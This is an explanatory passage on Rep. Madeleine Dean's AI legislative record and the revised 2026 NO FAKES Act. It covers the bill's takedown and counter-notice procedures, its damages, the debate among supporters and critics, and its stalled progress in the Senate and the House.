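Dean's record on other AI legislation is thin. In April 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Both votes against it came from Republicans, so Dean did not vote no. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The next month, the singer Martina McBride told a Senate hearing that the NO FAKES Act would be a "perfect complement" to the Take It Down Act because it would also cover fakes that are not sexual, Tech Policy Press reported.

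Senators at that hearing worried about a House plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Blackburn objected that it could override Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars using AI to copy artists' voices without consent. The plan was part of the Republicans' large tax and spending bill, which Dean and every other House Democrat voted against in May 2025. Since Democrats opposed the bill for many other reasons, her vote is weak evidence of her view of state AI laws. The Senate removed the AI provision in July.

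Dean made her best-known comment on a particular deepfake on September 30, 2025, after Trump shared an AI-generated video of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, in a sombrero and a fake mustache. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Dean confronted House Speaker Mike Johnson about the video in front of reporters, called it bigoted and racist, and told him to "call it out". Her bill might not have covered the video, because Trump could have argued that it was satire.

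She has said little about wider risks from AI, such as losing control of advanced systems or their use in weapons. In the 2023 and 2024 hearings, she came closest in May 2023, when she asked Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, what AI would mean for workers. He thought mass unemployment was very unlikely, but would be so serious that Congress should have an emergency jobs program ready. Dean called the answer "fascinating", and her time ran out. When she and Salazar brought back the NO FAKES Act in 2026, her office quoted her as saying that Congress "must catch up" with AI, but the rules she described were again about voices and likenesses.

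## The revised NO FAKES Act of 2026

### Reintroduction in May

On May 20, 2026, Salazar and Dean introduced a revised NO FAKES Act in the House as H.R. 8915. Coons and Blackburn introduced the companion bill, S. 4591, in the Senate the same day. This was the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, starting with a discussion draft in 2023, according to the law firm Manatt's analysis, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

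The House bill has ten sponsors, six Democrats and four Republicans. U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists Salazar as the lead sponsor and Dean as the first of nine cosponsors. Moran, Morelle and Becca Balint, a Vermont Democrat, are the other co-leads. The Senate bill began with 16 sponsors, eight from each party.

Dean argued that a clear federal right would help victims of deepfakes, including sexually explicit ones, and protect creative work. According to her office, she also wanted Congress to support innovation while preserving people's "privacy, safety, and dignity".

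*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists three changes since 2025. The sponsors added a counter-notice procedure, which lets people contest the removal of something they posted. They also exempted libraries, archives and research institutions, and made technical fixes for music streaming services. The limits on licenses and the 70-year maximum after death stayed the same.

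The Senate Judiciary Committee made further changes in June, which appear in U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). Under the committee's version, creditors could not seize a living person's right, even in bankruptcy. Heirs could renew the right more easily, because keeping an old recording or film on sale would count as active use. The estates of most famous singers could therefore probably keep the right for the full 70 years without releasing anything new. The committee also protected people who publish a replica that resembles a real person by coincidence, if the real person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. The House bill, dated May 20, lacks these changes.

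### A cloned voice, step by step

The sponsors' example of a victim who was not a celebrity is a Baltimore high school principal. The school's athletic director was arrested and charged after using AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. A similar, hypothetical case shows how the Senate committee's version would work. Ben, a high school student, clones the voice of Anna, a 15-year-old classmate, to make a clip in which she seems to insult other students, then posts it on a large video site.

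If the clip is realistic enough to count as a digital replica, Anna does not have to be famous or show that her voice is worth money. She has the right to decide whether anyone may use such a copy, and Ben never asked her.

Ben is liable because he made the clip available to the public, knowing that it was a replica and that Anna had not agreed to it. Labeling the clip as AI-generated would not protect him. A friend who shared it believing it was real would not be liable, unless the friend learned the truth and left it up.

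Ben would not be liable for making the clip and keeping it on his phone. Dean's office says the bill allows action against people who "knowingly create, post, or profit from" unauthorized copies, but the Senate text has no penalty for creating a replica that nobody publishes. The bill also keeps the 2025 test for AI tools, so the maker of a general voice-cloning program would usually not be liable for what Ben did with it.

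Anna or one of her parents could then send a written notice to the agent the site has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice must identify Anna, the clip's location, and a way to contact the sender. The sender must also sign it, on paper or electronically, and state a good-faith belief that the clip is an unauthorized replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.

If Anna did not know who posted the clip, she could ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering the site to identify the person. She would need to submit her notice and swear that she wanted the name only to protect her rights under the bill. If her papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and no judge would have to review her claim first. This would help a student identify an anonymous bully, but it would also help a politician identify the author of an anonymous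 parody, although a knowingly false notice could be costly.

### What the site must do

The site is not liable for Ben's clip until it receives the notice or a court order, unless it deliberately avoids receiving one. Once it receives either, it must remove the clip as soon as feasible and take reasonable steps to notify Anna and Ben. The bill sets no deadline in hours, unlike the Take It Down Act.

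As in the 2025 bill, the site must also remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint. It has to remove copies that were already online only if a notice identifies them. The site can choose its own fingerprinting method, but a match must be effectively certain to be the same material. Someone who trimmed or re-recorded the clip might therefore avoid a match, and Anna would have to complain again.

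Apart from the duties that follow a notice, the bill expressly does not require platforms to look for digital replicas. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) incorrectly states that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likeness content. The site would not have to search for fakes of Anna before anyone complained, or work out whether a new video was made with AI. But it would have to compare new uploads with the fingerprints of clips it had already removed, so a small video site would still need some system for scanning uploads.

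If the site follows the procedure, it owes Anna nothing. Otherwise she or her parents have three years from discovering the violation to sue. The minimum damages depend on the defendant:

| Defendant | Minimum damages for publishing a replica |
|---|---|
| An individual, such as Ben | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to meet its duties | $25,000 per work |
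| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

Anna could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if they came to more. If she won, the court would also have to award her reasonable legal fees, and it could add punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations. The highest figure is for sites that ignore the system altogether, which would reach $750,000 after 150 views if each viewing counted as a display. A video site that had not registered an agent within 90 days of the law taking effect would be presumed to have made no good-faith effort unless it showed otherwise.

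### Exceptions and the counter-notice

The bill keeps the 2025 exceptions for uses such as news, documentaries and satire. A news program could play Ben's clip in a report about the incident, because the clip would be the subject of the report. A documentary or biographical film could include a replica of a real person, and could fictionalize somewhat, as long as viewers would not think the person had really taken part. Fleeting or negligible uses are also exempt, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

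Ben might claim that his clip was satire. To contest its removal, he would have to send the site a counter-notice with his address, telephone number and physical signature. A notary would have to witness the signature in person, although Anna's notice needed no notary. Ben would also have to explain briefly why an exception applied, swear under penalty of perjury that he believed this in good faith, and accept that Anna could sue him in federal court.

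After receiving a valid counter-notice, the site could choose whether to put the clip back. If it "opts to" do so, it must try to send Anna a copy of the counter-notice promptly, then wait at least 14 days. If she or her parents sue, the clip must stay down. A site that leaves the clip offline can keep its safe harbor. Copyright law, by contrast, gives platforms a reason to restore material, because they are protected from claims by the person who posted it only if they restore it within 10 to 14 business days of a valid counter-notice.

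The new procedure therefore protects free speech less than its sponsors' description suggests. It gives creators a formal way to reply and lets platforms restore material safely, but it gives unwilling platforms no reason to do so.

### Supporters and critics

The bill's endorsers include groups that often disagree about AI. Record companies, film studios, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO support it, as do OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok. RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence, also supports it. SAG-AFTRA's members campaigned for the bill, and their open letter had 16,000 signatures two days before the Senate committee voted, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026).

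Some supporters had reservations. Spotify and the Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming services, welcomed the revisions but said there was more to settle. The National Music Publishers' Association endorsed the bill but also wanted protection against AI companies training on music without a license, which the bill does not address. The record industry's trade group, the RIAA, cited polling in which 92% of Americans were worried about deepfakes, but that figure does not measure opinion of the bill's takedown system.

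The main objection, raised by FIRE and the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, is that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability. Roll Call (2026) reported that Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made the same argument about financial incentives and called the counter-notice system "unworkable".

The sponsors answer that the exceptions already protect news, satire and other legitimate uses. The bill also keeps the $25,000 minimum penalty for knowingly false notices, and it would treat a notice as knowingly false if the sender failed to consider in good faith whether an exception applied. A politician who demanded the removal of an obvious parody could therefore face the penalty, but only if the parody's creator had the money and patience to sue.

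On this point the critics have the better argument. The exceptions would help a defendant in court, but a platform has to decide long before that, often with only the complaint as evidence. Under the bill, it would owe nothing for removing a parody by mistake, but could owe at least $25,000 for keeping up something that a court later ruled unlawful. A platform with a registered agent would owe only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That limit would not apply if the platform knew a video was a replica but reasonably believed it was satire.

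Bos also complained that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but not claims that existed on January 2, 2025, or state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 would survive, so Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, has an obvious interest in this compromise. Companies would still have to follow a mixture of state laws, but people in states with strong older laws would keep their existing rights.

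### The Senate committee vote and Cruz's objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, by voice vote, so there is no list of how each senator voted. Some members still had First Amendment concerns, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, sent the amended bill to the full Senate on June 24, a stage neither earlier version had reached.

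A contested bill can take days of Senate floor time, and ending debate usually requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. On September 30 Blackburn tried to avoid this by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

Cruz argued that the bill was not ready. He asked whether it might apply to satire from sites like The Onion or to the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", pointing to the hearings and committee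 work behind it.

The Onion is a weak example because it mostly publishes written articles, which cannot be digital replicas, and its satirical videos would have a strong claim to an exception. Trump's posts are harder to judge. Some are too crude to count as highly realistic, and others are clearly jokes, but a convincing fake of an opponent saying something damaging might be neither. The platform hosting it, and then a court, would have to decide whether it was genuine satire.

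Cruz had reasons beyond free speech to resist. He and Blackburn had been at odds since 2025, when a deal to block state AI laws for five years collapsed. An effort began in the summer of 2026 to include the NO FAKES Act in a larger package with limits on state AI laws and protections for children online. Cruz told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate, Raw Story reported. Yet he had supported the NO FAKES Act in committee and offered on the Senate floor to work with Blackburn on it, so his objection may have been partly a way to bargain over the details.

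If so, the two had not reached a deal by November 17, when Cruz again objected to unanimous consent. His objections have blocked the quickest way to pass the bill, but they do not show that a majority of senators oppose it. Passing it through the ordinary process would require scarce floor time.

### The House and the January deadline

The House has done much less. Its Judiciary Committee received H.R. 8915 on May 20, the day Salazar and Dean introduced it. Donaldson noted that the committee had not taken up the bill by June 22, and in late August BillTrack50 still listed the referral as its last action. Dean could not force a committee vote because she no longer sits on Judiciary and her party is in the minority until January.

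The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. The Senate would have to overcome Cruz's objection or find floor time, and the House would have to pass the same text. House leaders could skip the committee by using a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. The sponsors could also try to attach the bill to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, but the leaders negotiating that bill would have to agree. The bill will probably expire, because only a few weeks remain and no House committee has voted on it.

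The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, and the Senate committee would have to approve it again. They could reuse the text that the committee has already amended and approved, but they will lose Thom Tillis, one of the bill's four original Senate sponsors, who is retiring.

The Democrats' win in the midterm elections improves the bill's prospects in the House. From January they will choose the Judiciary Committee's chair, most likely Jamie Raskin, its senior Democrat, who led the impeachment team on which Dean served in 2021. Raskin is not a sponsor of H.R. 8915, so he may not support it. Dean will be in the majority for the first time since 2022 and could become the bill's lead sponsor. She would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where Cruz or any other senator could again refuse unanimous consent.
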